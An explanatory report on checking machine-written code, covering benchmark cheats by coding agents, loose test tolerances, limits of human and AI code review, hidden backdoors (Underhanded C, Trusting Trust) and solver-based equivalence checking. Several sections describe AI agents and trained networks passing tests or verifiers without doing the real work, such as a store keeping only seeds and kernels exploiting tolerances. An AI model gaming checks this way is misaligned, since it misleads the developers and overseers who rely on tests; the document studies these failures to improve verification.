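A coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data has become a popular example. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells it from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, who co-wrote the paper with the original account (Liu and colleagues). In that account, the values were never in the database, rather than stored and then lost in a crash.

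An agent working on a key-value store had made no progress for about 12 rounds when the speed jumped about sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the function meant to look up stored values. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a 16-byte seed. The agent's program kept only the seed and recomputed the value on each request. The tests compared the bytes that came back with the bytes that went in, and they always matched.

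The program was faster because it used less memory. In the group's main workloads, 250 million 100-byte values take up 25 gigabytes, while the seeds take up only 4 gigabytes, and a store that fits in memory doesn't have to wait for the disk. With real customers' data, which no formula can regenerate, the program would have returned nonsense. Liu and colleagues recommend test values that contain randomness hidden from the program, and tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure.

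Another of their cases is harder to judge. A store normally uses a hash function to scatter keys across its memory. One agent skipped this and used the low digits of each key as its address, which worked because the keys in the test data were consecutive numbers. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, two keys could get the same address and the store would silently return wrong answers. A test that shuffled the keys ruled out this shortcut, and using a proper hash function made the store 17% slower. But if the customer's keys will be consecutive numbers, the shortcut is a sensible optimization. Whether the program cheats depends on what the specification guarantees about its inputs, just as a kernel may rely on a fixed table size but not on its inputs being positive.

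### Why rounding gives errors room to hide

Testers of numerical code can't require identical outputs, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations therefore affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads, so it adds the numbers in a different order from the reference. KernelBench therefore accepts an output if every entry is within a small tolerance of the reference.

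A test's tolerance can be larger than the right answer, which lets a wrong output pass. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of 60 KernelBench problems at 16-bit precision, where the tolerance is 0.01. One of these is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the correct entries average about 0.0000025, about 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

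Two of their own machine-written kernels passed the test because of this gap. One filled in only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times as fast as the baseline. They investigated it because that speed is physically impossible for an operation that must read and write so much memory. The other applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers rather than whole rows, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. It scored a believable 1.741, and for two days they thought it was their best result. Neither kernel came from a model trained against this test.

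Tightening the tolerance for every operation can reject correct kernels. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter limit mostly removed kernels with very long sums, where harmless rounding alone can produce an error of about 0.0001. Those kernels were slow, so the average improved without any kernel getting faster. Even 0.0001 is much too loose for softmax, whose correct outputs stay below 0.00001 on all four sets of inputs in KernelBench-Verified. A softmax kernel that returned all zeros would therefore pass the hidden tests as well.

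Agarwal and colleagues measure error relative to the size of the correct output, requiring the overall error to be under 2% and the largest single error to be under 5% of the largest entry. They also check known properties of the operation, such as rows that sum to 1, which exposes both bad softmax kernels. These checks are clear improvements, though an entry less than a twentieth the size of the largest one could still be completely wrong.

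Averages can hide errors even more thoroughly. One KernelBench problem multiplies a table of about a billion predictions by a list of labels, one per column, and then averages a score over the whole table. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 used one label per row instead. With random predictions and random labels, the two averages agree to within 0.001. Scaling the inputs or reversing their signs leaves them random, so the kernel passed all four sets of tests. It ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Tests with predictions related to the labels, as in real use, could have exposed the error.

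### Pointing to the line

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found the Kimi kernel by having two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after all the corrections. Both models flagged six. A manual review cleared two, which relied only on fixed table sizes, and confirmed four as cheats. One of the four is debatable. It fills the output with zeros, then computes the running product of a row of numbers and stops when the product reaches zero. Zero times any ordinary number is zero, so the output is wrong only if a later number in the row is infinite or undefined.

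People can have that argument because they can read the code. The ReLU cheat is a comparison with the numbers 4,096 and 393,216. The Kimi error is the word "row" where "column" belongs. Once someone suspects a program, they can quote the offending line, others can confirm it, and the developer can write a test for it. Bulut's method could flag suspicious weight updates with a known error rate, but the updates contained no line that someone could quote for others to check.

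Someone has to become suspicious first, though, and in these cases the reason was often an implausibly large speedup. The softmax kernel's score of 1.741 was believable, and people may never read the code of a program that cheats for such a modest gain.

### What better tests can repair

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an accepted program can fail. Tests may miss a violation of the written requirements (the evaluation gap), the requirements may leave out something people want (the requirement gap), or real-world conditions may differ from those the testers assumed (the model gap).

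Better tests narrow the evaluation gap and sometimes close it. An adder for 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof of the one property tested. When a tester can't try every input, wider input ranges, hidden random values and relative tolerances help.

Krentsel and colleagues classify the database case as both a requirement gap and a model gap, because nobody had written that the store must preserve arbitrary values. That seems to understate the problem with the tests, which used only values that a formula could regenerate. The written rule, that a read must return the last value stored under its key, was sufficient. Taken as a rule about all possible values, it already excludes the agent's program, and any attempt to prove that the program satisfied it would have failed.

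Catching other failures takes a requirement nobody had written down or a test nobody had tried. Liu and colleagues measured speed in 30-second runs. Several of their stores would eventually reach a fixed size limit and shut down, and none reclaimed space from old data. Longer runs would expose both faults. Another store silently discards a new value if it finds no free place after 64 attempts, which, according to a comment in the code, "should be extremely rare". The speed score rewards leaving out the slow code that would handle such a case, and ordinary tests seldom trigger the case. Liu and colleagues think some form of verification is probably necessary for such failures.

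Tests also become less reliable as models learn about them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four fixed transformations, and that a model allowed to revise its kernel after each failure could adjust to the hidden tests without fixing the underlying bug. Zhong and colleagues try to address this problem with an automated loop that alternates between attacking a test program and repairing it. This removes the exploits that the attacker finds, but a stronger model may find others.

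Some errors, such as the matrix kernel's missing barrier, can go undetected no matter which inputs are tested. Finding the missing barrier requires analyzing every order in which the threads could run, including orders that the tester's machine never produces.

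## What people can learn by reading machine-written code

Someone reading the matrix kernel can notice that the barrier is missing, even if no test ever exposes the error. Reading a program also lets people find the code behind a behaviour and predict what would happen without it, which is very hard to do with learned weights. If a harness asks for permission before it runs a command, a text search will find the function responsible. A reader can then predict that deleting this function would let commands run without permission and leave everything else working as before. To learn the effect of deleting some of a network's weights, people usually have to run the network, because each behaviour depends on many weights that also affect many other behaviours.

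People can also compare two versions of a program line by line. If a new version changes three lines of an accepted one, they can concentrate on those lines and the code that depends on them. But further training usually changes most of a network's weights slightly, so a list of the changes is about as long as the list of weights.

Old and new code are much harder to compare when their parts don't correspond. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study of AI coding agents, researchers took finished reorganisations of real code, secretly removed one check from each, and asked agents to verify the work. When the code had only moved to new files, the agents restored the check in 36 of 36 sessions. After a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74. Reviewers face this harder kind of comparison when an AI replaces a program with a quite different algorithm.

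### How many defects reviewers find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in twelve programs of 75 to 528 lines and asked 29 developers to review them. Most of the problems concerned structure or documentation, but some were serious errors, such as a function that used base 8 when asked for base 16. Developers working without help found a median of 50% of the problems in a program.

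Older figures are similar. Reviewers in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found about 43% of defects when they read freely and 35% with a checklist. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites a much higher rate, from a product where inspection found 82% of the known defects. That percentage excludes defects nobody noticed, whereas experimenters who plant defects know the total.

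Telling reviewers that code contains a flaw helps only some of them find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, most of them experienced programmers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. In one version, an employee could buy a negative number of extra days off and receive money for them. Participants were much more likely to find the flaw in the other version, a textbook one in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 still didn't find it.

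Adding reviewers should help, but less than it would if each reviewer's chance of finding a defect were independent of the others'. Five such reviewers, each with a 50% chance, would all miss a defect only about 3% of the time. In practice, some defects are hard for almost everyone to find, and a hostile author would choose one of those.

### Flaws designed to survive reading

The Underhanded C Contest required entrants to write clear, readable C code with hidden malicious behaviour, according to *Underhanded C Contest* (2005), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog.

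The 2015 round concerned nuclear disarmament. It drew more than 40 entries, and the organisers designed the task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*). The program had to detect fissile material, so that one country could confirm that another was destroying real warheads. The hidden flaw had to let the second country pass off fakes. The winner's account, *Faking Fissile Material*, gives the complete source code, which at 66 lines is shorter than any program in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

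The contest doesn't provide a detection rate, because the judges didn't measure how many careful readers each entry would fool. It does show that malicious code can look harmless to human reviewers, and Wheeler (2020) cites such contests as evidence of this in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*. If reading is the only check, even a very short program may therefore fail Skalse's condition that the network has hidden no backdoor its checkers would miss.

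Entrants also had to make the flaw look like an honest mistake. A developer who finds such a flaw won't know whether the author is careless or hostile. They will reject or repair the program either way, but the author's intent affects how far they should trust everything else the author has written.

### Clean source code and a compromised compiler

People read source code, but computers run the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained why reading the source might therefore not be enough.

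Suppose someone alters a compiler to add a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the alteration. But people usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one, so the attacker adds a second alteration, which inserts both alterations whenever the compiler translates its own source. After building this compiler once, the attacker can restore the original source. Every later version built with the compromised compiler will still add the backdoor, even though neither program's source shows any trace of it.

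The known remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. The developer builds the suspect compiler's published source, *S*, with the independent compiler, then uses the result to build *S* again. The developer also builds *S* with the suspect compiler, *A*. If *A* came from *S*, this build and the second one should be identical, bit for bit, because compilers built from the same source should translate it in the same way. Thompson's backdoor would show up as a difference. The method assumes that the compiled output contains nothing that varies between builds, such as the time of day, and that the independent compiler doesn't carry the same backdoor. A match establishes that the compiler corresponds to its source, but people still have to read the source.

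Compilers can also mislead readers by accident. The compiler for the Rust language is supposed to reject any program that uses memory it has already released, unless the programmer marks the code as unsafe. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude found a five-line program that reads released memory without that mark, because of a fault that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. A reviewer who relied on Rust's rule would have had no reason to object to the program.

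### Twice as much code to read

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace with code writing because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents now write code faster than an experienced engineer can read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer completed. The monthly average rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

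The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI doesn't seem to make the remaining human reviews much quicker. In a survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of developers who often used AI said it hadn't reduced the time they spent on reviews.

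He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is some evidence that the company could safely read less, but these measures miss any defect that nobody has noticed yet. A database that very rarely and silently discards a value, like one Liu and colleagues described, could run for months before anyone thought of reversing the change.

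Reviewing machine-written code is easier for a developer choosing one GPU kernel than for a company with many changes to check. A search may try thousands of versions of the kernel, but the developer only has to read the winner. One group recommends deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. A company that does this could reserve its reviewers for code where a mistake would do serious harm.

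### Models as reviewers

Companies that can't read all their code increasingly have models read it. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways for models to find logic bugs, cases where software breaks a rule its programmers intended it to follow. These bugs rarely cause crashes, so ordinary automated tools tend to miss them.

The test used 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026, in the database SQLite, an image library and two compression tools. A model received the faulty source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It scored if the faulty and repaired versions gave different results on one of them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for Claude Mythos 5:

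| Method | How it works | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when told the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The model reads the code, looking for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | The model tries to argue that the code is correct and looks at where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | A tool runs the program on many generated inputs, with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
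| Symbolic execution | A tool treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break a rule | 0 | 2 |

Reading and reasoning clearly beat the two older techniques. Even in the symbolic execution trial with the rule supplied, the model found 13 bugs by reading the source, and the tool confirmed only two. Memory of published bugs can't explain all of the models' success, because in a separate round they found unknown bugs in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. Models are also improving quickly. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, found one of the 21 bugs through code review, while Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

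The last column of the table suggests that the models mostly failed for lack of a specification. When the models were given the rule, the two reading methods caught nearly everything. A much smaller test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) supports this. Claude caught five textbook errors, such as a mistake about leap years, every time. On bugs that only someone who knew the subject would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. For example, one function used the wrong method to estimate values between known rates. In all five runs, Claude missed this error, questioned whether the data was sorted, and then declared the code correct. Four models from three families showed the same wide range, so checking the code with a model from another family may not help.

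An AI reviewer also consists of learned weights, so a developer who uses one to check programs has to trust a network again. If the model reports a bug and supplies an input that triggers it, anyone can confirm the bug by running the program on that input, without trusting the model. If it reports nothing, the developer can judge that answer only by the model's general record, and Mythos 5 missed 10 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the source code alone. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms.

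Giving a person the model's review as a starting point doesn't help much either. Tufano and colleagues gave developers GPT-4 reviews that pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers found a median of 50%, the same as without the reviews, and didn't save any time. They mostly looked at the code that the reviews had flagged. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have submitted their own.

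### Programs that nobody can read

People can easily overestimate how readable programs are because they tend to picture well-written ones. A program could consist of a short loop that computes a neural network's output from a billion numbers stored in the same file. A reader would understand the loop but still know nothing about what the network does. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) make this point against the common assumption that anything written as a program is interpretable, in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*.

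An unreadable program can still be easy to verify if it has an exact specification, as AlphaEvolve's table of coefficients does. Reading the code matters most when there is no such specification.

Bashir and colleagues propose a way to measure readability, which they call LINT. One language model explains a program in ordinary English. A second model, which sees only the explanation, tries to rebuild the program. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the rebuilt version. For a set of *n* programs,

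LINT = (1/*n*) Σₚ *B*(*p*, *R*(*E*(*p*))),

where *E* produces the explanation, *R* rebuilds the program from it, and *B* is 1 if the two programs behave identically and 0 if they differ as much as possible. Each program gets five attempts, and the best one counts. The explanation mustn't go through the code line by line or use programming jargon, and a third model checks for jargon. Otherwise the first model could explain a neural network by dictating its weights, and the second could rebuild it perfectly without either explanation or program making sense to a person.

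To validate the measure, Bashir and colleagues compared plain C programs with obfuscated ones, which are deliberately made hard to understand without changing what they do. For each of ten simple tasks, such as sorting a list or playing tic-tac-toe, they paired a plain program with a winning entry from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. GPT-4 rebuilt every plain program and none of the obfuscated ones.

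Researchers tested 20 programs that a search algorithm had written for playing a strategy game. Programs rebuilt from explanations of the originals chose the same action in about 94% of situations, so the originals were readable in this sense. Agreement fell to 87% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each original, and to 73% when they added 23. Replacing a program with another from the same set also gave 73% agreement, so the explanations of programs with 23 useless lines were worthless by this measure.

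No people took part in the validation, so it shows only that the score tracks obfuscation for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Newer models might understand obfuscated code that would still confuse a person. The plain C programs also perform well-known tasks. A model told that a program lists the first 100 primes can write a correct one from memory, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the original worked.

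This makes LINT a poor guide to hidden flaws. Suppose a program sorts correctly except on one secret input. The first model might overlook the exception and describe an ordinary sorting program, which the second would then write. The two programs would agree on every input the score is likely to include, so the original would get full marks. A low score can be a reason to reject a candidate or ask for a clearer version. But an entry to the Underhanded C Contest might well score highly, since its author wrote it to be easy to read.

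## Proving short programs equal with superoptimizer methods

A developer who trusts one program may not need to read its replacement, because a computer can sometimes prove that the two give the same output on every allowed input. This is called equivalence checking, and it has been used longest in superoptimizers, tools that search for a faster or shorter program equivalent to a given one. Superoptimizers often find programs that nobody would have designed, and the search gives no reason to trust them. The people who built these tools therefore had to check the programs separately from the search, decades before language models wrote code.

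### From formulas to quick tests

*A Compact, Machine-Independent Peephole Optimizer* (Fraser, 1979) describes PO, a forerunner of superoptimizers. PO takes two neighbouring instructions, writes their combined effect as a formula, and looks for one instruction with the same effect. On the PDP-11, a minicomputer of the time, one instruction might subtract 2 from a register and the next might clear the memory cell that the register pointed to. PO replaced the pair with a single instruction that did both. Because PO compares formulas, the replacement is correct for every value in the register, provided that PO's description of the machine is correct. The PDP-11 description was 40 lines long and took Fraser an hour to write.

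PO could only merge existing instructions. In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, tried every sequence of instructions from a chosen set, first those of length one, then length two and so on, until one matched the original program. One of the results computes the sign of a number *x*, returning 1, 0 or −1. A compiler needed nine instructions for this, and Massalin's tool found four, with no comparisons or jumps:

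1. Double *x*, which pushes its sign bit into the carry flag, a single bit that records overflow.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the carry too. This leaves −1 if *x* was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled *x*, which sets the carry flag unless *x* was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

The last step gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

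Massalin's first version of the superoptimizer compared exact logical formulas for the outputs. It could check only about 40 programs a second, enough to find programs of up to three instructions. Running each candidate on a few inputs instead raised the rate to 50,000 a second and let it find programs of about a dozen instructions. Massalin then dropped the exact check, inspected the surviving programs by hand, and had yet to find a wrong one.

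The sign program shows how much that left to the person inspecting it. Its tests covered every whole number from −1,024 to 1,024, so they could not settle whether it handles −2,147,483,648, the input most likely to cause trouble. Doubling that number gives zero in 32 bits, but the third step still distinguishes it from an input of 0 because that instruction also subtracts the carry left by the second step.

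### The propose-and-check loop

In 2006, Bansal and Aiken restored the exact check in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*. Their tool ran each promising candidate on 18 test inputs, then passed the survivors to a SAT solver, which decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Contrary to Massalin's experience, they found a number of candidates that passed the tests but failed the exact check. Tests can miss such errors because many programs discard information as they run. For example, if a program checks whether two computed numbers are equal, random inputs will almost never make them equal, so a candidate that always answers "not equal" will look right.

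STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, introduced, combines tests and proofs in a loop:

1. The search proposes a candidate.
2. The tool runs it on stored tests and compares its outputs with the old program's.
3. If they all match, the tool asks a solver for an input on which the old and new programs differ.
4. If the solver finds one, the tool adds it to the tests and the search continues. If the solver proves that none exists, the candidate is equivalent.

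Running tests before attempting a proof saves a great deal of time, because STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests a second but far fewer than 100 proofs. Each failed proof also produces a new test input that will catch later candidates with the same fault. Schkufza and colleagues found that they needed few failed proofs to build a set of tests that predicted the solver's result well.

STOKE searches by making random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions. It usually keeps changes that make more output bits match the old program's or that shorten the estimated running time, and it sometimes keeps a bad change to avoid getting stuck. Counting matching bits can make a wrong program look nearly right. If the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, the correct output always contains a single 1, so a program that always returns zero is only one bit off. The zero program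 may slow the search, but it can't be accepted.

The search can also find programs that a compiler would miss. STOKE rewrote a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL in 11 instructions. The new version ran 1.6 times as fast as a leading compiler's best output and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. No series of small improvements to the compiler's version would produce this one.

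Only the third step determines whether a wrong program gets through, so even a malicious language model could do the search, provided the solver is sound and its model of the processor is correct.

### A better program that the solver rejects

Most recent tools use an SMT solver, which decides whether formulas about numbers, bits and arrays can be satisfied. Suppose an old program averages two 8-bit numbers, each between 0 and 255, by computing (*x* + *y*)/2 and rounding down. A search proposes this replacement:

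(*x* AND *y*) + ((*x* XOR *y*) >> 1).

AND keeps the binary places where both numbers have a 1, XOR keeps the places where exactly one does, and >> 1 shifts the bits one place to the right, which halves the number. The developer puts this query to the solver:

*Are there two 8-bit numbers x and y for which the old and new programs return different results?*

A solver can check whether two short programs are equivalent by turning each into a logic circuit. If the programs take two 8-bit numbers, it feeds the same 16 unknown bits into both circuits and requires at least one output bit to differ. It then tries values for some of the bits and works out what they imply for the others. When the values of a few bits lead to a contradiction, it can rule out every input that contains them. If it rules out all inputs, the programs are equivalent. A computer could simply try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit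 numbers, but there are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers.

For these two programs, the solver can return *x* = 200 and *y* = 100. Their sum is 300, which doesn't fit in eight bits, so it wraps around to 300 − 256 = 44 and the old program returns 22. In the new program, 200 AND 100 is 64, and 200 XOR 100 is 172, half of which is 86. It returns 64 + 86 = 150, the true average.

The new program is right for every pair. When two binary numbers are added, a place where both have a 1 counts twice and a place where only one does counts once, so

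*x* + *y* = 2(*x* AND *y*) + (*x* XOR *y*).

Halving both sides gives the new program, which never has to hold a number above 255. The solver rejects it because the developer used the old code as the specification, and the old code is wrong for 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs. Tests would have missed the disagreement if they had used only numbers below 128, because no sum would have wrapped around.

The repair is to specify the average over unbounded integers. For all *x* and *y* from 0 to 255, the program must return (*x* + *y*)/2 rounded down, where + means ordinary addition. The solver can work this out with nine bits, since the sum is at most 510. The query becomes:

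*Are there two 8-bit numbers x and y for which the program's result differs from their true average, rounded down?*

| Specification | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| The old program's output | Accepted | Rejected at 200, 100 |
| The true average, rounded down | Rejected at 200, 100 | Accepted |
| The true average, if *x* + *y* is at most 255 | Accepted | Accepted |

The developer can't use the solver to choose between the rows. Some programs, such as those that compute checksums, wrap around on purpose, so the old output is correct for them.

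Souper, a superoptimizer for the LLVM compiler tools, relies heavily on conditions like the one in the last row. In *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017) give the example of code that checks whether *a* equals *x* and differs from *y*. In general the code needs both comparisons, but if the program reaches it only when *x* is less than *y*, the first comparison is enough, and Souper can prove this. Souper can also check rewrites from other sources, including, as Sasnauskas and colleagues point out, untrusted organisations.

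Developers of both LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler have adopted optimizations that Souper suggested. When Souper ran automatically on LLVM's own C compiler, it made the compiler 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and Souper's developers didn't know why it was slower.

### When the old program has no defined answer

Compilers don't always have to preserve a program's exact behaviour. Programming languages leave the result of some operations, such as dividing by zero, undefined, and a compiler may assume they never happen. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, therefore check refinement instead of equivalence. A new program refines an old one if it gives the same result wherever the old one's behaviour is defined and adds no undefined behaviour there, but it may do anything where the old one's behaviour is undefined.

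In *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM*, Menendez and Nagarakatte (2016) write the requirement for a rewrite as a formula. For all inputs,

*φ* ∧ *δ*ₛ ⇒ *δ*ₜ ∧ *ι*ₛ = *ι*ₜ.

Here *φ* is the condition under which the compiler may apply the rewrite. The old code's behaviour is defined when *δ*ₛ is true, and its result is *ι*ₛ. The corresponding terms for the new code are *δ*ₜ and *ι*ₜ.

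This changes the outcome for the averaging programs. LLVM has a form of addition whose result is undefined if the sum doesn't fit. If the old program uses it, *δ*ₛ is false for the inputs 200 and 100, so the formula holds there whatever the new program returns, and the solver accepts the new program. It would reject a change from the new program to the old, because that would replace a defined result with an undefined one.

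Alive, a tool built on this formula, checks general rewrite rules before LLVM's developers add them to the compiler. Menendez and Nagarakatte describe a proposed rule for which Alive found a counterexample. The developer needed several revisions to find conditions that made the rule correct, and the six conditions in the final version also ruled out many cases in which the rewrite would have been correct. Menendez and Nagarakatte built a tool that finds such conditions automatically. For 73 of the 174 rules that had a condition, it produced a less restrictive one than people had written.

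Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares a piece of code before and after the compiler has optimized it. This approach, known as translation validation, dates from 1998. According to a University of Washington course page, comparing two particular programs is often easier than proving that an optimizer's code is always correct, but the comparison has to be repeated every time the compiler runs. A developer with one candidate and one reference implementation needs only one comparison.

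Alive2's developers ran it on LLVM's own test programs and found 47 new bugs. Their work also led to eight corrections to the document that defines what LLVM's instructions mean. Many companies rely on LLVM, yet its specification had gaps, and nobody could settle whether some optimizations were correct until people agreed on what the instructions should do.

### Loops, memory and hard arithmetic

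The query for the averaging programs has a fixed size because each program runs the same few steps on every input, but a loop may run any number of times. Tools such as Alive2 handle loops by unrolling them, which means writing out the loop body a set number of times and checking the result. With a limit of four, the check misses an error in the new program that first appears on the fifth pass, so it proves the programs equivalent only for inputs that need at most four passes.

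Souper does not support loops, memory or floating-point numbers. Sasnauskas and colleagues tried it on five published ways to count the 1s in a binary number, and it proved the first three equivalent. The fourth contains a loop, which Souper would have to unroll completely, and the fifth looks up answers in a table stored in memory.

Memory makes equivalence harder to prove because two addresses may refer to the same cell. Suppose a program writes 1 to address *p*, writes 2 to address *q*, and returns the value at *p*. If nothing else uses the two cells, replacing all this with "return 1" is correct when *p* and *q* differ, but the original returns 2 when they are the same address. A solver has to consider both cases, and ten memory accesses make 45 such pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that, without other information, the solver must allow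 each access to touch any object the program has in memory.

A solver that checks whether two floating-point programs produce identical bits will reject harmless differences in rounding. A developer who wants to allow these differences has to specify an acceptable error, and proving that the error always stays within that limit is a different and often harder problem than proving exact equality.

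Even short programs that use only whole numbers can be too hard to prove equal. Solvers are slow at multiplication, so STOKE treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function and assumes only that the same inputs always give the same output. From this, its solver can't prove that *x* × 2 equals *x* + *x*. This shortcut makes STOKE reject some correct programs, but doesn't make it accept incorrect ones. A riskier shortcut is to assume that programs refer to the stack, a region of memory for temporary values, only by fixed distances from one register. If a program calculates a stack address in some other way, STOKE's proof may not apply to it.

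### A search that found errors in the checker

A solver works from formulas that people have written to describe the processor's instructions. Bansal and Aiken took about two weeks to write theirs for the Pentium. If a formula is wrong, the solver's proof can be logically valid while its conclusion is false for the real machine.

In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) found that a neural network exploited such errors. They trained it on functions from open-source software to write faster versions than a standard compiler's. A version counted as correct if it passed a set of tests and two solver-based checkers accepted it. Each faster version that passed became a new training example.

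By this measure the network beat the compiler on 8.3% of the functions in the final evaluation. Shypula and colleagues then reviewed the winning programs by hand and put the true figure at 5.9%, so nearly three in ten of the apparent successes were wrong. In the wrong programs, the network had most often deleted the code after a conditional jump. Both checkers accepted one such program as equivalent, but gave the right answer once the researchers also removed the jump.

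The wrong programs were faster and the checkers accepted them, so training taught the network to write more of them without anyone intending it. A second network, trained with a more standard form of trial-and-error learning, beat the compiler on only 0.9% of functions, and human review did not change that figure. The network that found more real improvements also found more of the checkers' mistakes.

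This weakens the claim that a developer can ignore where a candidate came from. If a checker has a few rare errors, a random search may seldom run into them, while a search that learns from its successes can return to them repeatedly. Using two checkers helped less than one might expect, because both failed on the same kind of code. Once someone finds such an error, though, the developer can easily correct the formula and recheck every program accepted so far.

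### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can rewrite much longer programs than STOKE could. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 assembly programs, averaging 130 lines and many with loops, that a standard compiler had already optimized as far as it could. They trained a small model to make these programs faster. Its reward was the speedup, or zero if its version failed any test. On 200 held-out programs, 95.0% of its versions passed all their tests, up from 61.4% before training. The average speedup was 1.46×, counting failed or slower versions as 1× because the developer can keep the original.

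The 95.0% is a test pass rate, not the share of programs that are equivalent to the originals. Wei and colleagues use tests because no method can decide equivalence for all programs, and solver-based methods have so far handled only small programs without loops. They hid the tests from the model, which rules out the simplest kind of cheating. On average, the tests ran 96.2% of the lines of code but only 87.3% of the branches, the paths a program can take at each decision. A version that dropped an untested branch could pass every test and run faster. The earlier network learned a similar trick, although nothing in the reported results suggests that SuperCoder relies on it.

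One could ask another language model whether the two programs are equivalent. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of all pairs but only 59.0% of pairs of GPU programs, where guessing would give 50%. The models tended to classify two programs as different when their structure had changed a lot, and a good optimization may change it that much. Newer models may do much better, but their answers, like an AI reviewer's, would not establish equivalence without a proof.

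A 2026 system called LPG keeps the solver in the loop. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, use a language model to turn a single known optimization into a general rule. One of their examples starts from the fact that

((*x* XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57

always equals (*x* AND 94) XOR 53. The general rule replaces 173, 94 and 57 with any constants *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃, and the 53 with (*C*₁ AND *C*₂) XOR *C*₃. The model has to guess the pattern, and Alive2 checks the guess. In the first stage, where the model replaces particular numbers with symbols, LPG also sends any counterexample back to the model so that it can try again. A separate tool estimates whether the new code would be faster.

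LPG succeeded on 90 of 102 optimizations that LLVM users had suggested. It handled 74 of the 81 that involve only integers, 12 of the 16 that involve floating-point numbers, and 4 of the 5 that involve memory. An older system that searches without a language model handled 35 of the 81 integer cases. The language model greatly improves the search, and its mistakes only waste time as long as Alive2 catches them.

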